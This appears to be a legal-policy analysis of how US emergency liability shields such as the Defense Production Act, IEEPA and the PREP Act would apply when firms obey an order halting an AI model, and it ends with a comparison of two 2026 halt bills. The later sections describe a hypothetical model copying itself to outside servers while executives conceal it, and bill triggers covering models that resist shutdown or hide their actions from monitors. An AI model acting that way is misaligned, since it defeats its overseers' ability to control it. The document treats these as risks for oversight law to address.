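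The electricity statute covers fewer claims but deals more carefully with court rulings against an order. In 2005 the Energy Department ordered a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, to keep running, and state regulators later fined its owner, Mirant, for air pollution. Congress responded by enacting a protection in 2015. *House Report 112-586* contains a 2012 draft of it. Under the current U.S. Code, an act that is "necessary to comply" with an emergency order does not count as a violation of environmental law. If a court later stays or sets aside the order, the firm keeps this protection for what it did while the order was in effect. The law firm Hunton described an early use, a September 2020 order that let California's grid operator run gas plants beyond their air-quality limits.

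The 2015 amendment does not decide who pays for obeying an order that the Energy Department had no power to give, as a recent case shows. Consumers Energy had planned for years, with state regulators' approval, to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan in 2025. Shortly before the closure, the department ordered the plant to stay open. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that section 202(c) is for risks that call for immediate federal action, and that the department had not identified one. The vote was 3–0, according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle's *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (2026). The amendment should protect the company against environmental claims for the period when it was obeying the order. Consumers Energy joined the case to protect its right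 to recover the cost of running the plant from electricity customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was still considering that recovery when the court ruled.

The electricity statute protects a firm only for what it did while the order was in effect. A power company can shut down a plant once it no longer has to run it, but if a court stays an AI halt order, the developer must restart a large service, and its engineers may want several days to do that safely. A similar provision for AI should therefore allow a reasonable period for restarting.

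Copyright law protects a host from liability when it removes a user's material in good faith, even if the material turns out not to infringe. But when the host removes a subscriber's material in response to a formal notice, it keeps that protection only if it promptly tells the subscriber, who can then object. If the subscriber objects, the host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant has gone to court. Congress could set the same condition for AI developers. If that rule had applied during the June halt, a customer able to vouch for its users' citizenship could have objected in the first week, and Anthropic would have had to restore its access or get the Commerce Department to confirm that the order covered that customer.

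### When Congress ended the lawsuits themselves

In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had been intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. Customers filed dozens of suits against AT&T, Verizon and other telephone companies for helping. Under federal wiretap law, good-faith reliance on a court order or legislative authorization is a complete defense, but the companies could not use it because the government treated the program as a state secret. AT&T could not show a judge what officials had asked it to do, or even confirm that they had asked.

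Congress passed section 1885a in 2008. According to the U.S. Code's *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses*, a court must promptly dismiss a suit over assistance to an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that one of several grounds applies. One ground is that the special surveillance court ordered the assistance, and another is that the company never gave any. A third, for the disputed program alone, covers companies that had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that it was lawful. The judge decides only whether substantial evidence supports the certification. According to a summary of the U.S. Code text, the judge reads classified material in private, and the public ruling is limited to whether the case is dismissed and the legal rules used. The statute also applied to suits that customers had already filed.

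The Attorney General filed his certifications that September, and a trial judge in San Francisco dismissed the cases in 2009. The customers appealed, arguing that the law was unconstitutional because Congress had let the Attorney General decide which companies it would apply to, with no standard to guide him, and because a secret proceeding before a deferential judge was not a fair hearing. The Ninth Circuit rejected these arguments in December 2011. It held that Congress often makes a law's effect depend on what an official finds, and that the purpose of this law gave the Attorney General enough guidance. It also held that the judge's review, though limited, satisfied due process.

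The court also pointed out that the customers could still sue the government, and on the same day it revived such a suit, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. Ten years later it upheld the dismissal of *Jewel*, and no court in that case ever decided whether the surveillance was legal. Secrecy had made the claim against the government impossible to win, and the customers had already lost their claims against the companies.

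The certification procedure could still help when a halt order is unpublished. If it had applied in June, an official could have certified that the letter existed and what it required, and a judge could have read the letter in private. But the procedure would be a poor check on overcompliance, because the Commerce Department has little reason to complain that a firm stopped too much. The telephone customers had also lost privacy more than money, whereas Larkfield's freight broker has a contract and a $10 million loss. A law that cancelled the broker's claim after the fact would raise the separate question of whether the government had taken the broker's property.

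### A defense does not pay the bill

A legal shield can fail, or a firm can decide that settling is cheaper than relying on it. *Hercules v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996, involved two firms that had settled. In the 1960s, the government used the Defense Production Act to obtain the herbicide Agent Orange for the military from Hercules and a smaller company, Wm. T. Thompson, which made it to the government's formula. Veterans who blamed their illnesses on the chemical sued the manufacturers, who settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of this and Thompson about $3.1 million. Both then sued the United States to recover these payments and their legal costs.

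The manufacturers argued in part that Congress had meant section 707 to hold them harmless for obeying government orders, so the government must have agreed to cover them if they were made to pay anyway. The Court disagreed by six votes to two. It read section 707 as giving a firm a defense against a claim, and found no promise in it to reimburse a firm that paid one. The Court was also unwilling to find an unwritten promise in the contracts, partly because an open-ended promise to cover future lawsuits would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

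A footnote may matter more to AI firms than the holding. In it, the Court left undecided the government's argument that section 707 protects a firm only against customers whose orders it delayed to fill the government's first. That reading would exclude the veterans' injury claims. If it is right, a clause copied from section 707 would block the freight broker's suit but not a suit by the patient whom the pharmacy failed to protect after Larkfield shut its model down.

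*Hercules* also means that a developer cannot count on an official's assurance during a crisis. Someone at the Commerce Department might tell Larkfield's chief executive that the government will "stand behind" the company if it shuts down tonight, but a court probably would not enforce that assurance without a statute and an appropriation.

Some of the other statutes provide money for the cost of obeying an order, but not for lawsuits. Under section 1881a, as renewed in 2024, a communications firm that receives a surveillance directive can challenge it in court, is paid for its help at the prevailing rate, and is immune from suit for helping. Under section 202(c), if the parties affected by an electricity order cannot agree on terms, the regulator may set them, "including the compensation or reimbursement" that one should pay another. A regulator with that power over an AI halt could divide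 Larkfield's compute bill between the developer and its cloud provider, which none of the other clauses would allow.

### The developer and its cloud provider

No court is known to have applied any of these clauses to an AI company. If Congress attached the words of section 707 to a halt order and Larkfield stopped serving its model for 45 days, the clause would bar the broker's claim for $10 million in lost profit, because those damages would result from compliance. It would probably bar the claim even if the broker alleged that careless testing provoked the order, because the clause depends on what caused the loss, not on who was to blame for the order. It is less certain that the clause would bar a claim for the broker's $740,000 in fees. Section 707 bars "damages or penalties", and a customer seeking a refund for a service it never received can argue that it is asking for neither.

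I doubt that a court would let Larkfield use the clause to avoid its compute bill too. Larkfield might argue that it lost its revenue because it obeyed, so its failure to pay its supplier $247 million resulted "indirectly" from compliance. But the supplier did what the contract required and is asking for the agreed price, not for damages. Larkfield's reading would also let a firm under a halt order stop paying its landlord.

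Section 707 may protect a cloud reseller even if another company was the one that complied with the order. As first enacted, the clause protected a person from liability for the results of "his" compliance, but Congress deleted "his" in 1952. The text now covers any person for losses that result from compliance, whether or not that person was the one who complied. AWS, which withdrew the two models in June because Anthropic asked it to, would therefore have a good argument that it is protected. It would lose that argument if a drafter restored "his".

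IEEPA's wording treats the two firms differently. The first sentence discharges only the obligation of the person who complies, so the reseller would have to rely on the second sentence from the start. The discharge also applies only "to the extent thereof", so Larkfield would be free of its duty to serve the broker for only 45 days. If the order covered foreign users and Larkfield cut off everyone, the first sentence would not cover the American customers, and Larkfield would have to rely on the second and prove good faith.

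The electricity and surveillance clauses would protect neither the AI developer nor the cloud provider. The U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government* covers companies that offer remote computing, including cloud providers. But it protects them only for assisting an intelligence agency, not for switching off a model because the Commerce Department demands it.

The larger obstacle is that each liability shield covers only orders issued under its own statute. The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting things made and delivered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before using the Act's priority and allocation powers over it. An order to reserve computing power for the military might qualify, but an order to switch off a dangerous model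 fits the Act poorly. IEEPA requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property, so it could reach Larkfield's customers in Toronto more easily than the freight broker. If Congress creates a new power to halt AI models, firms that comply will have no shield unless Congress writes one.

### A pause that companies agree to in advance

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government bring competing companies together to make a voluntary agreement for national defense. It protects them when they carry out the agreement, even though the government has not ordered them to. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in August 2020 to set up an agreement on medical supplies. Frontier developers and cloud providers could in principle use it to agree on how they would all pause a dangerous kind of model.

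Under the U.S. Code text of section 708, a company that a customer sues for breach of contract can plead that the breach "was caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. The company must still do everything possible to limit the customer's losses. For Larkfield, that might mean offering the broker an older model the same day or helping it move to a competitor. Section 707 has no such requirement. Section 708 also gives companies a defense to antitrust claims, because rivals that agree to withdraw their products together could otherwise be sued. The company has to prove that its action was within the scope of the agreement, and the defense fails if the other side shows that the purpose was to violate antitrust law.

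To get this protection, companies must go through a slow and public procedure. The official in charge must normally consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies. Meetings to develop the agreement require seven days' notice in the *Federal Register* and a full transcript. The Attorney General must then publish a finding that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. These steps take too long to complete during an emergency, so the companies would have to finish them beforehand. An agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it. A company that refused to sign would remain free to keep its model running, which is a serious weakness if that model is the dangerous one.

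### Shields that expire

Congress often gives emergency laws an end date, so the liability protection in them can lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. *When cyber threat sharing laws lapse*, by the law firm Constangy, lists privacy, contract and antitrust claims among the claims the Act blocked. The Act expired on the night of September 30, 2025, because Congress failed to agree on a funding bill that would have extended it. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported the next morning that companies no longer had the protection.

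Congress revived the Act and then let it lapse again (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The protection was therefore in force in early December 2026, but due to expire within days. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the Act through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

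A company that loses this protection can stop sharing information until Congress acts, but a developer must still obey a halt order after its protection expires. The Defense Production Act avoids this problem because the termination clause in the U.S. Code exempts sections 707 and 708, so a firm that obeyed an order keeps its defense even if the power to issue new ones has lapsed. Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act's powers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records one such extension, from January to September 2026.

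## How PREP Act immunity works and what it would cover in an AI halt

The PREP Act protects firms more fully than most of the clauses compared above, and at least one AI bill borrows its test for willful misconduct. Congress passed the Act in December 2005, when the government was preparing for a flu pandemic and worried that the risk of lawsuits would keep drug companies from making the products it needed. The Act later covered the COVID-19 vaccines, so courts have had several years to work out its limits. The current Act could not protect Larkfield because it applies only to drugs, biological products, medical devices and certain respirators. Congress would have to copy its terms into a halt statute, where some of them would have odd effects.

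### From declaration to immunity

Under 42 U.S.C. § 247d-6d, immunity begins with a declaration by the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Secretary must first decide that a disease or other threat to health is an emergency or a credible risk of one. The declaration then recommends making or using particular countermeasures and specifies the disease, period, population and area that immunity covers. No court may review the declaration. The Secretary can amend it, but an amendment cannot take away immunity for a product that people have already used.

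The Act protects the federal government, manufacturers, distributors, the officials and others who run a vaccination or treatment program, and the health workers who give the product to patients. A "manufacturer" includes anyone who supplies a service or component used to develop the product, and a "distributor" can be a trucking company, a warehouse or a pharmacy. If an AI statute used these definitions, the first would cover the company that rents computers to Larkfield, and the second would cover the reseller. AWS, which withdrew two models in June without receiving an order itself, would have faced little risk of liability under such a statute.

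Everyone on the list is immune from suit and liability under federal and state law for "all claims for loss" that arise from or relate to someone's use of the product. "Loss" means any type of loss, including death, injury, fear of injury, property damage and business interruption. If a vaccine made half a factory's workers ill and the factory closed for a week, the factory's owner could not sue the vaccine manufacturer for the lost output. Larkfield's freight broker has a very similar complaint.

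### The willful-misconduct exception

The Act has one exception, for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove all of the following about what the firm did or failed to do:

- It acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
- It knew that it had no legal or factual justification.
- It disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

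Suppose a manufacturer skips a safety check to get its vaccine out a week before a rival's. That may be reckless, but a plaintiff would struggle to show a wrongful purpose, since companies normally try to beat rivals to market. The Act tells courts to apply a stricter standard than negligence or recklessness, and lets the Secretary narrow the definition further by regulation. The proof must also be "clear and convincing", which is a higher standard than in most civil cases, where a plaintiff wins if its account is more likely than not to be true.

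The procedure is demanding too. The plaintiff can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, and in most cases must first apply to the Act's compensation program. The complaint must be sworn and must describe each act of misconduct in detail. The plaintiff must file it with medical records and an affidavit from a physician who did not treat the patient, certifying that the product caused the injury. Three judges then consider any motion to dismiss. The plaintiff cannot demand documents or question witnesses until those judges have ruled and a higher court has decided any appeal by the defendant. The plaintiff therefore has to allege in detail what a company's executives knew and intended before being able to demand any of the company's files.

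Manufacturers and distributors have a further protection when federal health or drug law regulates their conduct. That conduct counts as willful misconduct only if the government has brought an enforcement action over it and obtained a remedy, such as a conviction, an injunction, a civil payment or a recall. If officials never act, or drop the matter, a private claim fails even if the evidence is strong.

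An AI bill that copied this rule would have to specify whether a halt order is itself an enforcement action. The PREP Act counts a mandatory recall as an enforcement action if the government imposed it because the company refused a voluntary one. A recall called for in the Secretary's declaration does not count as enforcement by the Food and Drug Administration. If Congress treated halt orders the same way, a developer that obeyed promptly might never face an enforcement action, in which case nobody could use the exception against it.

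No plaintiff is known to have won a willful-misconduct claim. In *Sookra v. Pfizer Inc*, Judge Millett (2026) identified only three cases in which anyone had brought one. A judge dismissed the earliest, *Zelig*, in July 2021 after the plaintiff filed no opposition. In *Watts*, a suit against the federal government, a single judge dismissed the claim, then withdrew that order because the Act requires three judges, and left a new panel to rule on the motion. Even after *Zelig*, the defense lawyer Bexis (2024) wrote that he and his colleagues knew of no one who had tried such a claim, which he called "quite difficult to pursue".

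The remaining case concerns Taylor Sookra, a 14-year-old who died in December 2021, four months after her second dose of Pfizer's vaccine. The medical examiner attributed her death to heart failure due to inflammation of the heart muscle and listed a COVID-19 infection as a significant condition. Her parents sued in December 2023. A single judge dismissed their federal claims, rejecting those against Pfizer because the parents had not first gone through the compensation program. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside and sent the case to a three-judge panel. By then the suit had been pending for two years and seven months, and no court had considered whether Pfizer did anything wrong.

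According to an article in Trial (2026), a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, the Act offers the injured "no real remedy". The record is consistent with that claim, but it could also mean that vaccine makers rarely committed willful misconduct. Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

For an AI halt, the difficulty of proving misconduct matters less than the kind of injury the exception requires. A "serious physical injury" must threaten life, cause permanent damage, or need medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Judge Hartz (2026), in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, noted that even after willful misconduct "there can be no recovery for lesser injuries". With vaccines, this rule excludes claims for a week of fever or a closed factory, but still allows claims for the most serious harm a vaccine can do. A halt mostly costs people money. The immunity covers business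 losses but the exception does not, so if Congress copied both unchanged, customers and investors who had only lost money could not use the exception. The broker would lose even with proof of willful misconduct by Larkfield.

### Contract, consumer and constitutional claims

Until July 2026 it was unclear whether the immunity covered breach-of-contract claims. Brianne Dressen volunteered for a trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in November 2020 and suffered debilitating injuries. Her consent form promised that the company would pay the costs of treating research injuries, but also warned that a federal order might limit her right to sue. AstraZeneca rejected her request for compensation, and she sued for breach of contract. A trial judge in Utah let the case go ahead, reasoning that although the vaccine had caused her injury, AstraZeneca had caused the breach. According to Reed Smith's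 *Tenth Circuit Holds That PREP Act Preempts Vaccine Breach of Contract Claim* (2026), this was the only decision in the country to allow any theory of liability against a vaccine manufacturer.

The Tenth Circuit reversed that ruling. Hartz reasoned that the Act bars "all claims for loss", whatever their legal label, and that the losses it lists include business interruption, which companies regularly sue over under contracts. Congress also knew how to exclude contract claims, because it had done so less than two months earlier in a statute protecting gun manufacturers. The trial judge had worried that immunity would let a company refuse to pay volunteers even the $125 it had promised for each visit. The Tenth Circuit did not decide whether the immunity went that far, but held that such a result would not be absurd.

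Other courts have read "loss" more narrowly. In North Carolina, workers at a school clinic gave a 14-year-old football player a COVID-19 vaccine over his objection and without his mother's consent. In *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education*, Chief Justice Newby (2025) held that the Act covers only tort injuries, so it barred the family's battery claim but not its claims under the state constitution. The Ninth Circuit had held in *Maney v. Brown* in 2024 that the Act bars federal constitutional claims. Private developers rarely face constitutional claims, but the North Carolina reasoning could leave them open to contract claims, because a breach of contract is not a tort injury either. The Tenth Circuit considered that reasoning and rejected it for contract claims.

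The highest courts of Maine, Nevada and Vermont have upheld the immunity against tort claims, according to the defendants' filing in the Maine case (Pierce, *Brief in Opposition*, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the Nevada and Vermont cases. A federal court in Louisiana dismissed a challenge to the Act's constitutionality because the five plaintiffs lacked standing (Bloomberg Government, *Covid-19 Vaccine Patients Denied Bid to Invalidate Emergency Law*, 2025).

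The main consumer protection ruling is *Texas v. Pfizer* (2024). The state accused Pfizer of misleading the public about how well its vaccine worked. A federal judge dismissed the suit in a two-page order, holding that Pfizer was immune, that federal law displaced the state's claims, and that the statements were not part of any consumer transaction. Because the order gives three grounds and little explanation, it is weak authority on the immunity alone. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting Pfizer, still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026 on its case page, *Texas v. Pfizer Inc* (2025).

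Bloomberg Law's *Covid Test Swabs Not Shielded from Patent Liability, Court Rules* (2025) reports that a maker of testing swabs could not use PREP Act immunity against a competitor's patent infringement claim. The judge wrote that the immunity is "primarily concerned with shielding claims that arise from physical harm". If other courts read a clause copied from the Act the same way, it would protect Larkfield against the poisoned pharmacy patient's claim but perhaps not against the freight broker's. Congress can avoid this dispute by stating in the bill whether the immunity covers contract claims and purely financial losses.

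### Three cases under three tests

Congress could keep the PREP Act's broad immunity and change only the exception. Suppose that three versions of a halt statute all bar claims "relating to" compliance with an order. One copies the willful-misconduct exception. Another lets a plaintiff with any kind of loss sue if the firm was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless, either before the order or while obeying it. The last protects whatever a firm does in good faith to obey, much like the second sentence of IEEPA's liability clause. They would probably produce these results:

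| Case | PREP Act test | Gross-negligence test | Good-faith test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer obeys and a hospital's service stops | Developer wins | Developer wins, unless it was extremely careless in how it stopped | Developer wins |
| A developer hides a loss of control, brings on the order, then obeys | Developer wins against customers and perhaps investors | Customers win if the concealment led to the order | Developer wins if only its obedience matters |
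| A cloud provider cuts off unrelated customers by mistake | Provider probably wins | Provider wins after a slip and loses after extreme carelessness | Provider wins if the mistake was honest |

A hospital uses Larkfield's model to check drug doses. The Commerce Department orders an immediate halt. Larkfield warns every customer and stops the service within the hour. The hospital loses $3 million because it has to send patients elsewhere, and one patient dies after a dosing error that the model would have caught.

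Larkfield wins under every test. The hospital cannot use the PREP exception because it has lost only money. The patient's family can invoke the exception, but obeying a binding order is close to the opposite of acting for a wrongful purpose without legal justification. It is also not gross negligence or bad faith. The tests differ mainly in Larkfield's legal costs, which would be lowest with PREP-style immunity.

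Suppose instead that the order gave hospitals 24 hours to switch to another system, and Larkfield cut them off at once because nobody had read the second page. The gross-negligence test might now let both the hospital and the family recover. The PREP test would still protect Larkfield, because failing to read a page is not intentional wrongdoing. A good-faith test that required only honesty would also protect it.

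The family would probably sue the hospital as well. The PREP Act protects hospitals and nurses along with manufacturers, but immunity limited to AI developers and cloud providers would not cover the hospital. The hospital probably could not make Larkfield contribute to whatever it had to pay. Congress would need to decide whether organizations that rely on a halted model should also be immune.

Larkfield's engineers discover that the model has copied itself to outside servers. The executives tell nobody for three weeks and keep signing new customers. An employee then informs the Commerce Department, which orders a halt, and Larkfield obeys within the hour. The freight broker loses its $10 million.

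The executives' conduct might meet even the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct, because they hid the problem on purpose and without justification. They would dispute the last element by claiming they had expected to contain the copy before it did any harm. A court would not reach that dispute in the broker's case, because the broker has no physical injury.

The broker might reply that the concealment caused its loss and the halt was only a consequence. Dressen made a similar argument when she called AstraZeneca's broken promise the real cause of her loss. Hartz answered that an event can have several necessary causes, and that the Act applies if the vaccine is one of them. By the same reasoning, the immunity would apply to the broker's claim because the broker would have lost nothing without the halt.

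Investors could face the same problem. If Larkfield's shares fell on the day of the order, the company could argue that the investors' loss "relates to" the halt. That argument might defeat a securities-fraud suit that would be strong under current law. A court might refuse to read the clause so broadly, and investors sued several vaccine companies after 2020 over their statements. But Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that preserves securities claims.

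Under the gross-negligence test, the broker could sue, but it would have to show that the concealment led to the order, for example because Commerce would have accepted a smaller restriction if Larkfield had reported the problem in the first week. OpenAI's standard terms already lift the cap on damages for gross negligence, so at least one developer has accepted a similar standard in its own contracts.

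Larkfield honestly believed that it had to obey the order, and obeyed at once. If the good-faith test applies only to the act of obeying, Larkfield is protected even though its dishonesty brought on the order. To prevent this, Congress would have to add that a firm loses protection if it knowingly hid from the government the facts that led to the order.

Under the PREP Act, a health worker or program organizer who follows the Secretary's recommendations cannot be guilty of willful misconduct if health authorities receive notice of any relevant death or serious injury within seven days of its discovery. An AI version could protect a developer that reports a loss of control within seven days. Larkfield, which kept quiet for three weeks, would lose its immunity. This would give developers a reason to report early, and the government may value early reports even more than fast compliance with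 a later halt order.

The Commerce Department orders a cloud provider to stop running one of Larkfield's models. An engineer works from the wrong list and shuts down machines used by 400 customers who have nothing to do with Larkfield. One of them, an online retailer, is offline for nine hours and loses $2 million.

The PREP Act protects some mistakes. Newby describes *Cowen v. Walgreen*, in which a pharmacy employee accidentally gave a COVID-19 vaccine to a customer who had come for a flu shot. The court dismissed her suit. The vaccine she received was a covered countermeasure, but the retailer's machines were not running the halted model. The retailer could sue if the AI clause protected only the suspension of the model named in the order. If the clause protected everything "relating to compliance", the retailer would probably lose, because the engineer would not have touched its machines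 without the order. It would also lose if the engineer had shut the machines down out of spite, since it suffered no physical injury.

A gross-negligence test would excuse an ordinary mistake, but it might not excuse an engineer who clicked past three warnings or a provider that left the retailer offline for two days after finding the mistake. A good-faith test would protect any honest mistake, however careless, unless the statute also required the firm's belief to be reasonable.

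Limiting what the immunity covers would handle the retailer's case better than adjusting the fault test. The electricity statute protects only acts "necessary to comply", and shutting down the wrong 400 customers was not necessary. Under that wording, the provider would have no special protection, although standard cloud terms like those of AWS might still limit the retailer to service credits.

### Supplying a product and withdrawing one

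Unlike the PREP Act, which protects companies that put a product on the market in an emergency, a halt shield would protect companies that take one off. In 2005 Michael Leavitt, then the health secretary, told Congress that the proposed law would remove "the liability risks that dissuade companies from producing pandemic countermeasures", as quoted by Millett. A drug company can refuse to develop a vaccine, so the government offers immunity partly to persuade it to take part. A developer could not lawfully refuse a halt order. The FRONTIER Act section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobedience, and willful violations would be crimes. If each day counted as a single violation, ignoring a 45-day order would cost up to $450 million. The government therefore does not need a shield to get the developer to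 take part, though a shield might make the developer act faster or argue less.

Courts have also hesitated to apply the PREP Act when the complaint is that someone did not use a countermeasure. Bexis notes that courts had not extended its protection to nursing homes that allegedly failed to use countermeasures. The health department took a wider view in some cases, such as when a provider gave a scarce product to someone else. In an AI halt, almost every claim would be about not having the product, so a clause that borrowed the words "administration" and "use" would miss most of the claims it was supposed to stop.

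Unlike vaccine manufacturers, which did not start the pandemic, a developer under a halt order may have created the danger, as in the concealment case. Immunity would then protect the developer from the consequences of its own conduct. This is the most important difference and the best reason for Congress not to copy the exception unchanged. The concern applies less to cloud providers, which usually have no part in designing or testing the model.

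The rule that requires a government enforcement action also depends on how closely a regulator oversees the product. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a vaccine before patients receive it outside a trial and can inspect the factory afterwards. If it finds nothing to punish, that is some evidence the company behaved properly. No federal agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. If the Commerce Department did not bring a case against Larkfield, it might have lacked the staff to investigate or wanted the company's cooperation in fixing the model.

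One part of the PREP Act does deal with withdrawal. The declaration must allow extra time after its end date so that manufacturers can arrange the product's return or disposal and others can limit its use. A halt statute could adapt this rule to cover the restart period.

### The argument from certainty

Despite these differences, the need for speed favors an immunity that firms can be certain of. Hartz wrote that nothing would make the health sector "flinch more quickly than the specter of financial ruin" from lawsuits. With that immunity, Larkfield's general counsel would mainly have to confirm, on the afternoon of a halt order, that the order was real and covered the company. Under a gross-negligence test, the lawyer would also have to consider what customers might later find in the engineers' messages, and a cautious lawyer might want another day to check.

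Exceptions also affect firms that behaved well, because plaintiffs will allege whatever fault removes the immunity. The Tenth Circuit had a similar worry that if the PREP Act exempted contracts, injured people would rewrite their complaints as contract claims, as patients once did with malpractice suits. The court also held that, because the Act expressly grants immunity from suit, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss can appeal immediately instead of waiting until after a trial.

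The PREP Act provides less certainty than this argument assumes. It took more than 20 years for a federal appeals court to hold that the immunity covers a claim like Dressen's, and the court left open whether a company can waive its immunity by contract. That question would be central to an AI halt, because the customers with the most to gain from suing are those whose contracts guarantee uninterrupted service. If developers can waive the immunity, large customers will demand a waiver, and Larkfield's lawyers will again have to read several hundred contracts on the night of the order. If they cannot, the guarantee is worth nothing during a halt, and customers should not pay extra for it.

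Congress could also give firms certainty about stopping without protecting their earlier conduct. When the order arrives, Larkfield has already concealed the problem for three weeks and cannot undo that. An exception for concealment might still make it slightly slower to comply, because the broker loses money only if Larkfield obeys. That effect is probably small, since defying the order would bring penalties of $10 million a day and possible prison sentences for executives. The exception would have more influence three weeks earlier, when the executives were deciding whether to report the problem.

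## What the AI bills of 2025 and 2026 say about liability

In July 2026 members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government order a halt directly, without relying on export law. Neither bill protects a firm against customers' claims if it obeys such an order, and neither compensates the firm for its losses. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, grants immunity in words taken from the PREP Act, but only to the auditors who inspect AI developers.

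### Two versions of a halt order

Rep. Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the halt power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Lieu unveiled it after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The two bills compare as follows, in the form their sponsors introduced them:

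| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has happened | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who must obey | The company at issue, if it earns at least $500 million a year from the technology | The developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly takes part with them |
| Duration | No expiry date | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable |
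| Review by the department | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days | Hearing request within 10 days, decision within 30 more |
| Review by a court | Petition within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims |
| Civil penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| Criminal penalty | None | Up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |
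| Protection from private claims | None | None |
| Payment for losses | None | None |

Lieu's bill applies only after a covered incident, which can be a model resisting a lawful shutdown, a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. A model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend also counts. That category has no minimum harm, so an order could follow a fairly small incident, although the action the order requires must be proportionate.

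The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act before any harm occurs. The Secretary would first have to find a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model giving people help unavailable from public sources with a weapon. A preliminary determination would be enough for a provisional order.

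On the public facts, neither bill would clearly have authorized the June order against Anthropic. Fable 5 looked for software flaws because Amazon's researchers told it to, so it was not pursuing a goal of its own, and Lieu's bill excludes structured testing anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to show that the model gave help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available, but Anthropic had found that eight other models could do the same exploit task. Officials may have had better evidence than they published.

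Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for a halt order, which would complicate contract disputes. Courts treat a temporary obstacle as pausing a contract and a lasting one as possibly ending it. In the first week, Larkfield and its freight broker would not know which they faced, and the broker would have to decide whether to wait or move its dispatch desk to a competitor for good. Petitioning the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, and five days without a response would count as a refusal.

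Under the FRONTIER Act, a first provisional order and a first final order could together last 135 days, though the developer can sometimes shorten this. If Larkfield asked for a hearing on the first day, Commerce would have to decide within 30 days, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it. Larkfield could also apply for rescission, and Commerce would have 14 days to answer. A customer might therefore argue that a developer unnecessarily prolonged the halt by never asking for a hearing.

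### Who has to obey

The company that resells Larkfield's model could also be a covered company under Lieu's bill, because the definition includes firms that operate "a system that incorporates" the technology and offer it to others. But the order goes to the company "at issue". If Homeland Security named only Larkfield, the reseller would be withdrawing the product because a partner asked, as AWS did last June. A supplier that only rents out computers probably falls outside the bill.

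The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem better. Its orders bind any person who has "actual notice" and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. The wording resembles the federal court rule on who must obey an injunction. Once the reseller learned of the order, it would have its own legal duty to stop and could tell its customers so. It would also face the $10 million penalty if it continued.

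The same words might affect what Larkfield owes for compute. Under terms like those in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, fees stop if a regulator's binding demand forces the supplier to suspend service. Larkfield could argue that the order binds the supplier too, since the supplier knows about it and runs the machines. The supplier would reply that the order forbids only one model and that its machines remain available for any other work. The supplier probably has the better argument if the order stops Larkfield from serving a single model, and a weaker one if it stops a training run that was the reason for the contract.

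The prohibition might also apply to the freight broker. If the broker kept sending requests to the model through a channel Larkfield had overlooked, it could be taking part in the forbidden deployment. The criminal clause also covers anyone who willfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, so a broker that threatened to sue unless Larkfield kept its service running might risk criminal liability, depending on how it worded the letter.

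Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model, including those fine-tuned (trained further) on a customer's own data. A hospital that had paid to fine-tune Larkfield's model would lose its version along with the original. The order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, so Larkfield could not restore service by quickly training a copy on them.

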